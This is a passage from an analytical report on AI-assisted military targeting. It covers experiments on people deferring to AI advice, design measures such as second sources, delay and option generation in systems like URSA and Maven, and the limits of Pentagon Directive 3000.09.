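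The immediate cause in Minab was bad data. Delay alone would not necessarily have corrected it, since the wrong entry had already survived about nine years without time pressure. Checking a recent image or running a search that reached the analyst's note would have caught the mistake, but the order for an overwhelming first day left less time for such checks. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed several of these failures together, including too much reliance on AI. On the present evidence, the software contributed mainly indirectly. It let Centcom assemble a very large target list with few people, some of whom relied on it to detect problems they had not looked for themselves.

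The speed of targeting also creates a problem that checks on individual targets cannot address. Hehir points out that the law of war requires a proportionality assessment for each strike but not for all strikes combined. If 1,000 strikes in a day each kill ten civilians and each is lawful on its own, 10,000 civilians will have died without anyone having to decide whether that many deaths were acceptable. When targeting was slow, the shortage of staff and targets limited the total, though nobody had designed it as a protection. A commander with Maven can remove that limit in an afternoon, and no rule requires the commander to replace it.

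## Experiments on whether slowing people down improves their decisions

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same decision and change only the time they have, the advice they see or the way they give an order. A real war doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody can repeat the first day of the war against Iran with slower reviews to see whether the school survives. But no one dies in these experiments, and most participants have been students or members of the public rather than soldiers.

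### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people carry out simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot was guessing.

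When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in a second, online experiment did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and people changed their answers 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

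People could look at the last image for as long as they wanted, so hurry did not cause this. But looking longer could not help much because the symbol was gone. Extra time is more useful to an analyst who can spend it on a new photograph.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that the robot said it could be wrong and then disagreed half the time. But participants could hardly have discovered that its advice was useless, because nobody told them which answers were right. Two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time will disagree in about 40% of rounds, or roughly five in 12, and this robot disagreed in about six. When two equally accurate observers disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is equally likely to be right, so a sensible person might switch about half the time. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task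 than themselves. They seem to have assumed that nobody would give them an untested machine, and an officer might assume the same.

The experiment mainly tests the effect of disagreement. The robot's objections were not based on any information, unlike the warnings in Kabul and on the *Vincennes*, and they made people's decisions worse. An army that adds a second system to argue with the first, as Dan Summers proposes, will therefore benefit only if the second system's objections are right often enough.

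Emotional weight may also have had some effect. In both experiments, the odds that people changed their first answer were about 1.6 times as high when it was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. This reluctance did not help people tell civilians from enemies, because the robot's advice was random and a person who stuck with "civilian" would spare a misidentified enemy as readily as a real civilian.

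Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, so their numbers are not a reliable estimate of how often a trained targeting officer would give way.

### Cadets, civilians and radiologists

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge the aircraft by its shape. A human analyst or an algorithm then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

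People with the least background in AI switched their answers 20% of the time after getting the algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures measure how willing people were to change their answers, not whether the changes were improvements. In a further analysis that comes closer to measuring judgment, the share of changes that were corrections rose with knowledge of AI from about half to nearly 70% among people who had done badly in practice rounds.

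Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers also looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, which gave estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

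This may not show discernment, because the cadets also changed their answers less often overall. To tell, one would need to know how often they accepted advice that corrected a mistake. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The researchers infer that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

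These last figures are hard to interpret. The paper says it counts trials in which the AI contradicted the person. But its count for the cadets is 516, close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The paper therefore probably treats some people as having rejected the AI's advice when they simply kept an answer that was already right.

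The two groups also differed in ways other than military training. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which would mean that nobody had tested serving officers for it before. They say researchers should next study sergeants and mid-career officers.

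An experiment with radiologists provides some evidence about experienced professionals doing their own work. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

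Experience protected them somewhat, but these were specialists looking at the kind of image they see every day. Good software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has worked for months with a system that is nearly always right may therefore defer to it more than a student who spent 12 rounds with a robot.

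### What a time limit changed

Everyone in the aircraft experiments was in a hurry, so those experiments cannot isolate the effect of hurry. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to look at a pair of faces and decide whether they matched. The participants then saw facial-recognition software's answer, and relied on it more when they had less time. This may not be a mistake, because a person who has seen two faces for only two seconds knows less about them and so has more reason to rely on the software.

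In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, limited the time to think instead of the time to look. They used seven questions whose obvious answers are wrong. (In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had rigged to answer some questions correctly and to give the obvious wrong answer to others.

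In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was rigged to be right and 31.5% when it was rigged to be wrong, and they were more confident than people without one. When they consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 people had only 30 seconds for each question. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. These results do not support Gupta, who applied the study to war and wrote that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would give in to a wrong answer. The limit did lower accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on a question without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others.

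The third experiment had 450 people. About half received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice. It also gives d′, the measure of skill from the example of the three reviewers. Here it measures how well people told right advice from wrong advice, rather than fighters from civilians.

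| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

A d′ near zero means that people followed the chatbot about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They did so even with unlimited time, presumably because many who consulted it had not solved the question themselves. Shaw and Nave found no significant difference between the two groups in how selectively they followed advice. Slowing a reviewer down may therefore achieve little if the reviewer still trusts the machine.

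Pay and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show which mattered.

Officers care about much more than 20 cents, so experiments without stakes may make people look more careless than officers would be. But officers seldom get this kind of feedback. An officer who approved a name from Lavender in 20 seconds, as one of Abraham's sources described, would not have learned a moment later whether the man was a fighter. (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect.)

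Pressure to do well doesn't always help either. According to *How Performance Pressure Influences* (2024), pressure improved people's use of AI advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others.

### The moral cost of giving an instruction

The experiments described so far concern honest mistakes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They had people instruct a machine to do tasks in which cheating paid, and compared different ways of giving the instructions. People asked for cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do.

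Suppose a manager will get a bonus if the sales figures look good. If he has to type "add 10% to every figure", he can hardly avoid noticing that he is ordering a lie. If he can instead move a slider from "accuracy" towards "profit", he may get the same false figures and tell himself that he only chose a goal. The lie is just as wrong, but the slider makes it easier to justify to himself because he doesn't have to put it into words.

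Officers using military software can similarly avoid being explicit. They can lower the minimum score on a target list, or demand another 100 targets by morning, without having to say "include some policemen". If the effect carries over to war, armies could restore some of the moral weight of these decisions by making commanders write down what changing a setting will do, including how many more civilians they expect to die.

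This is probably the best experimental support for keeping emotional weight in decisions, but it applies only to some of them. Most participants in such an experiment presumably know that cheating is wrong, so reluctance is all they need. An officer facing an ambiguous target also needs discernment, which having to spell out the order would not necessarily provide.

People also use other people to distance themselves from selfish choices. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who chose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. It also cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person. An all-human chain of command would therefore not remove the temptation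 to act selfishly through others, although a machine might strengthen it.

Delegation can also make people behave better. In the article's own experiment, people played a game in which group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and delegating to artificial agents made them more cooperative. Perhaps this was because they had to commit before anyone else had provoked them. If so, the result supports Heller's argument that people should set targeting rules in advance. Whether delegation does harm may depend on whether a person has to state a rule or can leave it vague.

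### Making people think before they see the advice

Some researchers have tried to reduce deference with "cognitive forcing", which means designing tasks to make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), about AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

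Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on AI advice, using a task about planning healthy meals. These designs make people decide before they see the machine's suggestion, make them wait for it, or show it only when they ask. People relied less on wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than when the system explained its suggestions. However, they tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who enjoyed thinking or scored well on an intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong. Petrov believed that it mattered who was on duty, and the same may be true of target reviewers.

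When people follow wrong advice less often, they may only be trusting the system less, and so may reject its good advice too. Any test of cognitive forcing for targeting should therefore report how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice, as Shaw and Nave did.

Having people decide before they see advice cannot be a complete remedy. Holbrook's participants and the aircraft spotters did this, and many still changed right answers to wrong ones. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still have helped. *Thinking Twice* (2026), which studies a design that asks for judgment in stages, suggests one reason people still make these mistakes. When people notice a conflict, they think harder, but they may use the effort to justify their first answer instead of considering another, much as the team in Kabul did for eight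 hours.

Simply waiting may be the weakest way to improve decisions. Psychologists compared ways of making people reflect and found that a brief delay did not work. They recommended training people to avoid common errors, asking them to justify their answers, or paying them for accuracy. Delay helps only if people use it to find or reconsider evidence.

*An Experimental Comparison* notes that people often find the designs that best reduce overreliance frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much interruption can lower performance. A reviewer who waits two minutes for advice about a mobile launcher may also lose the target. An army can order its officers to use software they dislike, but an annoyed officer may type the same justification for every strike. Experiments in which volunteers plan meals for half an hour cannot show whether officers would do this after six months of war.

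### Feeling and moral advice

Experiments have so far given little support to Morkevicius's claim that an awareness of life's fragility makes people take killing seriously, at least if that is supposed to make them judge better. In the comparison of ways to make people reflect, inducing emotion was the most effective way to make them rely on intuition instead. That would be harmful on trick questions, where the intuitive answer is wrong. The effect on a moral decision is harder to predict, because a feeling of unease may be the first sign that something is wrong with a strike.

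People may also be less willing to rely on a machine for moral judgments than for visual ones. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a field study in which a robot or a person gave advice on ethical military decisions. People advised by the robot often doubted its grasp of morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better.

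This result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to make the moral decision and software to do the rest. But it relies on participants' written accounts of themselves, and someone who has deferred to a machine may sincerely believe that he reached the same conclusion alone. The division between the moral decision and the software's work is also less secure than it looks, because an officer who would never let a computer decide how many civilians may die might still accept its estimate of how many are in the building.

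### An experiment that would test the preservation view

No published experiment seems to have tested the preservation view directly. To do so, researchers would give officers a list of simulated targets, some lawful and some not, and assign each group one kind of difficulty. One group might have to wait, another might watch a film about the families living near the target, and a third might have to persuade a colleague. They would then count how many civilians each group approved as targets and how many lawful targets it rejected.

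The test need not be large. If officers without added difficulty wrongly approve 20% of the civilians on the list, researchers would need about 900 decisions about civilians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. If each officer judged 30 civilians, among other targets, that would take 30 officers per group, or perhaps two or three times as many because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

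Officers in such a test would know that nobody would die, so the film might move them less than a real strike would. This would make the results for delay and disagreement more reliable than the results for emotional weight. The US Army could include this comparison in its next exercise with Maven.

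## Building delay into military software

Nobody seems to have run that comparison yet, but companies already sell targeting software, and their engineers have to decide how easily people can act on it. Much of this depends on details, such as which word appears beside a man on a screen, or whether a button works before the officer has opened a second report. In one American programme, ethicists had a say in these details from the start.

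### What URSA's ethics advisers changed

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) to help patrols in cities tell attackers from bystanders before meeting them. In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who ran the programme, compares the task to guarding a checkpoint. When a van approaches at 55 miles an hour, soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it contains explosives or children. They put up a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or warning shots, and learn from how the driver responds.

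URSA's drones would do the same in the street. According to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone would fly up to a stranger, give him an instruction, such as to turn north, and observe whether he obeyed. A person would then review the video and the stranger's responses and help decide what to do. DARPA met its advisers on law and ethics before it hired the engineers. The advisers persuaded DARPA to make three changes, which Holland Michel describes.

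The advisers had the software call people "persons of interest", never "threats", so that a soldier would not jump to the wrong conclusion. Brian Williams, who led the group, also had a legal reason, which was that no court had said a machine could designate someone a threat, though he acknowledged that no court had forbidden it. The milder term is also more accurate, because if few people in the street were hostile, most of those URSA flagged would probably be harmless, as with the gun detector in a crowd.

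But a vague term also withholds information. A man who has ignored one instruction and a man who has ignored four get the same label, but a patrol would want to know the difference. Soldiers might also learn within weeks that "person of interest" is the software's term for a threat, and react accordingly. The older language persisted in descriptions of the programme and its technology. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* still describes the aim as "rapidly discriminating hostile intent", and the contractor Kitware says its technology supports "threat detection". Colour can also undo a careful choice of words. The law professor Rebecca Crootof told Holland Michel that red dots on a screen would affect people differently from happy faces. He found that two companies' demonstration videos for computerised gunsights showed blood-red boxes.

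DARPA had also wanted URSA to work out people's intentions by itself, but dropped this at the group's urging. Root's remarks suggest why it would have been difficult. He told Nextgov/FCW that anyone who stayed in the street after the warnings "would then have hostile intent", but soon added that such a person might be deaf or have a good reason to be outside. He had also learned that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent. Someone having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. Root also admitted that the drones could terrorise the population.

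Repeated warnings can make a harmless person look much more dangerous than he is. Suppose that 1 in 100 people approaching a patrol is hostile, that hostile people ignore each warning 90% of the time, and that harmless people do so 20% of the time. If each response is independent of the others, someone who ignores three warnings has a 48% chance of being hostile. But a deaf man who misses the first shout will miss the next two as well. If the harmless people who ignore one warning ignore them all, the chance is under 4%. Root's suggestion of varying the signal, for instance by shining a laser on the ground, would help. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, point to a lack of research on how reliably software recognises some kinds of human behaviour.

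DARPA gave up much of what it had set out to build when it stopped trying to have the software judge intent. Somebody still has to judge it, and an operator who sees that a man has ignored three warnings can make the same mistake as the software. Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, told Defense One that he was less comfortable with automation that makes judgments than with automation that presents facts. URSA inevitably does some of both, because choosing which people to flag is a judgment.

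Last, DARPA changed who would use the system. It had pictured a device on the wrist of a soldier at the front, but Williams's group advised against this at its first meeting. A soldier under fire has no time to question what the device shows him. DARPA instead built the system for a dedicated operator far behind the fighting, who has less reason to be afraid and more time to think. But the operator has to pass on what he knows. During a ten-second radio exchange, a van at 55 miles an hour travels about 250 metres, and two-thirds of the time the soldiers at the checkpoint had is gone.

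Daniels and Williams argue that developers must allow for the operator's thinking time when they first design a system. The law requires soldiers to treat people of unknown status as civilians, so a system that is unsure about someone should check with its operator before doing anything that might harm that person. If a proper look takes eight seconds and the design allows five, the operator's approval is a poor safeguard. They admit that this kind of analysis may add cost and work for developers.

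### Second sources, written reasons and dissent

In Courtney Bowman's example of an engineered inefficiency, a user might have to find a second source of intelligence before acting on an indication from Palantir's software that enemy troops are moving. Holland Michel observed that Palantir's public demonstration of a new product in 2023 did not appear to include such a rule. The software reported an enemy movement, suggested sending a drone for a closer look and proposed three plans to intercept the force. The drone's pictures would have given the user a second source, but the software apparently did not require the user to wait for them. The demonstration is weak evidence about the product itself, because a sales video may leave out steps that customers get.

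Maven's new ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target is more recent evidence, and comes from a system in use, though the only source for it is one unnamed person. Unlike in Bowman's example, the software does the checking, and an officer has to stop only when it finds something. Armies have more often advertised removing delay. By 2023, the US Army said it had cut its targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in live tests.

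A second source helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the second just repeats the first in half of cases, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. For the school in Minab, a second database might have copied the old entry, but a new satellite photograph could not have. A good rule would therefore specify what counts as a second source.

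An army could also require officers to write down their reasons for each strike, including what they believe the target is, how many civilians they expect to die and what would change their minds. Daniels and Williams want developers to keep a similar plain-language record of legal and ethical risks, including the points at which a system might fail. In the experiments on reflection, asking people to justify an answer worked better than a brief delay. Officers would also find it hard to disown a written estimate of civilian deaths afterwards.

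Another possibility is to assign a second reviewer to argue against each strike. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, recall Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an authority figure pressed people to harm a stranger. Many participants stopped obeying when a peer rebelled or just asked whether they should be doing this. French and Lindsay think that software could ask such questions. That might help, but Milgram's participants presumably stopped partly because another person was refusing alongside them, and a machine may not have that effect.

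### Software that offers options

French and Lindsay mainly propose using AI as an option generator. It would present several courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks, and a person would choose. They insist that it must never present only one, because a single option takes on the force of an order. A 1992 flight simulator study supports them. An automated checklist suggested shutting down the first engine, although the ordinary instruments showed that the second was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The crews with the automated checklist also talked less before deciding.

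But every option the software offers may be an attack. Palantir's demonstration offered three plans, all to intercept the enemy. An officer choosing among them would have satisfied French and Lindsay's rule without considering whether to attack. A better rule would require at least one option without an attack, such as following the target, and would have the software describe it as fully as the others.

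French and Lindsay also propose that software report facts neutrally. In Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, US marines killed 24 unarmed civilians after a bomb killed one of their own. A later analysis found that the marines had missed signs that a car was harmless, including that it rode too high to be carrying heavy explosives. Software might have displayed, "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load," followed by a reminder that the rules allowed them to fire only if somebody fired on them.

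These messages are not quite neutral, since somebody decided that the car's height mattered and the marines' dead comrade did not, though that choice seems defensible. French and Lindsay also describe the *Vincennes* as a case of people trusting a computer too much. But the crew misread correct data, so the case supports the reminders better than the warning about too much trust.

### Delegating within a commander's intent

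Some designers want humans to exercise judgment earlier, instead of slowing down later decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct control of robots is too slow and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. It proposes that commanders treat a robot somewhat like a junior officer. The commander states the mission's purpose, the desired result and the limits, and the robot works out how to proceed. Western armies call this approach mission command.

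Their fictional example is a medical evacuation, not an attack. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach him, and his commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one partly under trees. He tells it to stay concealed and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but cannot get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour partway through.

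Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it is. Waiting could have killed the soldier, and a longer drive was unlikely to kill anyone else. With a weapon, acting would usually be riskier than waiting, because a commander cannot undo a strike by disapproving of it later. An armed robot that reaches a limit and loses contact should therefore normally hold fire. Delegation also makes the original order more important. If a commander spends twenty minutes setting the limits on an attack, and a colleague challenges those limits, the robot's speed afterwards may matter less. But if the commander just copies the limits from the day before, nobody will have considered the civilians who are there now.

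### What the reduction view would build

A supporter of the reduction view could accept many of these aims and automate most of the steps. The safest steps to automate are those that can only stop a strike. Software could compare every target with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and religious sites, estimate who is inside the blast radius, and block the order if either check fails. Ronald Arkin's governor contains vetoes of this kind. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020) describes software that checks the orders for an unmanned mission before a commander sends it out, so the check takes no time from anyone during an attack.

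The same supporter would remove delay that protects nobody. Moving a detection by hand through eight or nine systems, as American staff did before Maven, takes time and gives people chances to mistype a coordinate. It is harder to tell whether a step where somebody reads the file protects anyone. If a reviewer catches one bad target in every 1,000, an army that watches the reviewer handle 200 targets has an 82% chance of seeing no catches. It might then abolish the reviewer's job, even if the reviewer would later have caught an error and saved a family.

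Vetoes also have less obvious drawbacks. If ten independent automated checks each wrongly block 5% of lawful targets, they block about 40% in total. Officers would soon look for ways to override them. More seriously, a check that can only stop strikes may still lead to more bad ones, because people pay less attention when they expect an alarm. In a flight simulator experiment that French and Lindsay describe, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while people without one noticed 97% of the same problems. If those rates applied to targeting, an alarm would have to catch about 93% of bad targets for officers using it to do as well as officers alone.

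No list can cover everything either. French, in *War and Technology*, tells of Michael Campbell, a marine colonel in Somalia whose superiors ordered him to destroy three tanks beside a poor settlement. The turrets turned towards his troops, and his men begged to fire first. Something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out, because the crews had abandoned the tanks overnight and the children had been playing in them. Every automated check would have approved those tanks. (As with Petrov, people remember the story because he was right.)

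### One truck under both designs

Holland Michel imagined a truck backing into a passage in a suspected launch area. If the truck will be out of sight in four minutes, the two programmes lead to different decisions about it.

Under the preservation design, the screen labels the truck a "vehicle of interest" and withholds the kill probability until the commander has recorded his own view. Because nobody has confirmed that the nearby buildings are military, he needs a second source, and the drone starts searching the compounds for people. The software offers the options of using artillery, using a smaller missile, or following the truck until it reaches open ground. A second officer points out that nobody has seen a rocket. The commander types two sentences and decides after three minutes.

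Under the reduction design, software checks the no-strike list within a second and finds nothing. The unconfirmed buildings trigger a block, so the drone scans them automatically and finds no one. The block lifts after 30 seconds, and the commander presses the button. This design protects the neighbours better than the original chatbot did, but none of its checks cover what is in the truck.

If the truck is carrying water, the driver probably survives under the design with the longer review and dies under the one with the shorter review. If it is carrying rockets, the longer review may give the crew time to fire them at a town. Suppose, hypothetically, that the longer review catches 70% of mistaken attacks, each of which would kill 4 people, but lets 40% of real launchers fire, killing 5 people each time. On average, it then saves 2.8 lives for each harmless truck and loses 2 for each launcher,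 so it saves lives overall if fewer than about 58% of the trucks are launchers.

That threshold depends heavily on how quickly the target can do harm. If the same intelligence concerned a warehouse that would still be there next week, waiting would do almost no harm, and a review would be worthwhile even if nearly all such warehouses held rockets. A single waiting period would be too long for some targets and far too short for others, so software could require a full review for buildings and a shorter one for vehicles, and reserve the longest review for cases where the drone can keep watching.

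### Routine clicks and moral crumple zones

Deliberate delay works only while people use it to think. If 1 target in 200 is wrong and an officer reviews 40 a day, he meets a bad one about every five days, and for the other 199 the quickest thing to do is agree. Officers who have to write down their reasons start pasting in text, and a colleague assigned to object learns which objections annoy the commander least. In a Pentagon war game in 2019, an Army participant warned that if a person presses only one button in a kill chain, it should not be the "I believe" button. With four more buttons, that person could still accept the system's judgment without checking it, five times instead of once. Warnings may not help much either. French cites research on pilots who accepted poor computer-generated flight plans even though they had the tools to improve them.

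Even a useful delay can get people killed under fire. In Holland Michel's rooftop example, requiring the soldier to check a second source and write down a reason before firing would leave teammates exposed to a sniper. URSA's designers avoided this problem by moving the device off the soldier, but companies build gunsights for exactly that situation. The preservation view has little to offer at the moment a soldier fires a weapon with such a sight. Its supporters would have to focus on where armies issue these weapons and how soldiers train with them.

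The reviewer may also take the blame for a process he could not control. M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose the reviewer has 30 seconds per target, cannot see how the software reached its recommendation, and did not choose the threshold. He can still be blamed for missing the software's error if he approves a strike on a school, or for ignoring a correct recommendation if he rejects a launcher that later fires. Holland Michel notes that investigators have criticized pilots who crashed after ignoring a machine that was right.

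Some of the measures meant to restore judgment would add to the reviewer's burden. An officer who writes his reasons on a form puts his name to the decision, while the general who demanded 300 targets by morning may have signed nothing. Carol Smith, who helped write guidelines on responsible AI for the Pentagon, told Holland Michel that everyone involved should share responsibility. Crootof replied, in effect, that armies hold few people responsible for accidents even now, and American law generally protects contractors from liability. The *Vincennes* and Kabul cases support her, since nobody took much official blame for either. The reviewer's burden may therefore be mostly private, as an officer spends years going over the same 30 seconds because he thinks he should have noticed something.

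A fairer form would record what the software showed the reviewer, how long he had, and who set the pace and the threshold. The reviewer also needs the power to slow the queue, because a delay that somebody else controls is only nominal.

### What a tester would measure

Renic's advice on decisions to go to war can help with testing military software, although he did not write it for individual strikes. He wants governments to keep some "slack", or time and room to deliberate, because a system with no spare capacity breaks when conditions change, as supply chains did during the COVID-19 pandemic. He also wants tests for "suffocation points", where people can no longer exercise control. For Renic, control includes both the ability to intervene and the inclination to think about ethics, so an officer with a working abort button may still have lost control.

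For targeting, a tester could plant false targets, such as schools, in a reviewer's queue and raise the pace until the reviewer stopped finding them. If officers catch 80% of the planted schools at 10 targets an hour, 75% at 20 and 30% at 40, review breaks down somewhere between 20 and 40, and the army should set its limit below that point. The test should run for months, because officers who check carefully in the first week may be approving targets out of habit by the tenth. It should also include days when the software fails.

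As in the experiments on advice, the tester would need to count both kinds of mistake, and also time each decision. Comparing results with and without each step would show which steps catch mistakes. French adds that the kind of error matters as well as the number. A medical system that made fewer mistakes overall, but regularly underestimated one race's chance of survival, would be wrong to use. Similarly, a targeting check that halved mistakes in cities but doubled them among herders might look good on average.

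URSA's trials offer a partial model. Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor, recruited 150 role players to act as hostile and harmless people and respond to the system's signals, then surveyed them about it. Even a trial of that size may be less conclusive than it seems. If 15 of the role players were attackers and the system caught all 15, it could still miss almost one attacker in five in the long run. Role players also know that nobody will shoot them. Root worried about innocent people who lose their temper with a drone, but role players paid by the day have much less reason to get angry and throw a rock at it.

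## Rules on which decisions must stay with people

An army that builds good checks into its software can remove them in the next update unless a rule forbids it. Such a rule might require a person's signature approving each attack, enough time for that person to examine the target, or human judgment, meaning that the person weighs the evidence and is able to refuse. A signature is the easiest to require and to check, but the officer in Gaza who called himself a stamp of approval shows that it can mean very little.

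The best-known attempts to set limits are a Pentagon directive, the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the contract terms of the AI company Anthropic. All three focus on weapons that attack without human approval. They have much less effect on software that recommends targets to a person deciding in a hurry.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases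 of urgent military need.

How much review a system gets depends on how the directive classifies it.

| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A weapon that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Autonomous, and needs both senior reviews |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review |
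| Software that is not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association pointed out this omission, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one. According to CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, the phrase has not changed since 2012 and has been central to the American position at the UN.

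The vagueness has a reasonable defence. Sailors under missile attack cannot approve every shot, while an officer who sends a weapon to hunt vehicles near a town can think for an hour before launching it. A single standard would be too strict for the sailors or too lax for the officer. But a commander who gave reviewers 20 seconds per target could call that appropriate, and nothing in the text would clearly prove him wrong.

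The directive's word "allow" means that designers must make judgment possible, for example with displays that trained operators readily understand and data sources that staff can audit. The directive also requires training and appropriate care, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many decisions a person may make in a day. Apart from requiring senior officials' signatures, it therefore mainly protects the opportunity for judgment.

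Those early signatures may matter more than an operator's approval during an attack, because officials reviewing a design can argue for weeks without the risk that a launcher will escape. They must also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise stop or request further instructions. These limits help the person who activates the weapon know who might die.

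### Speed as American policy in 2026

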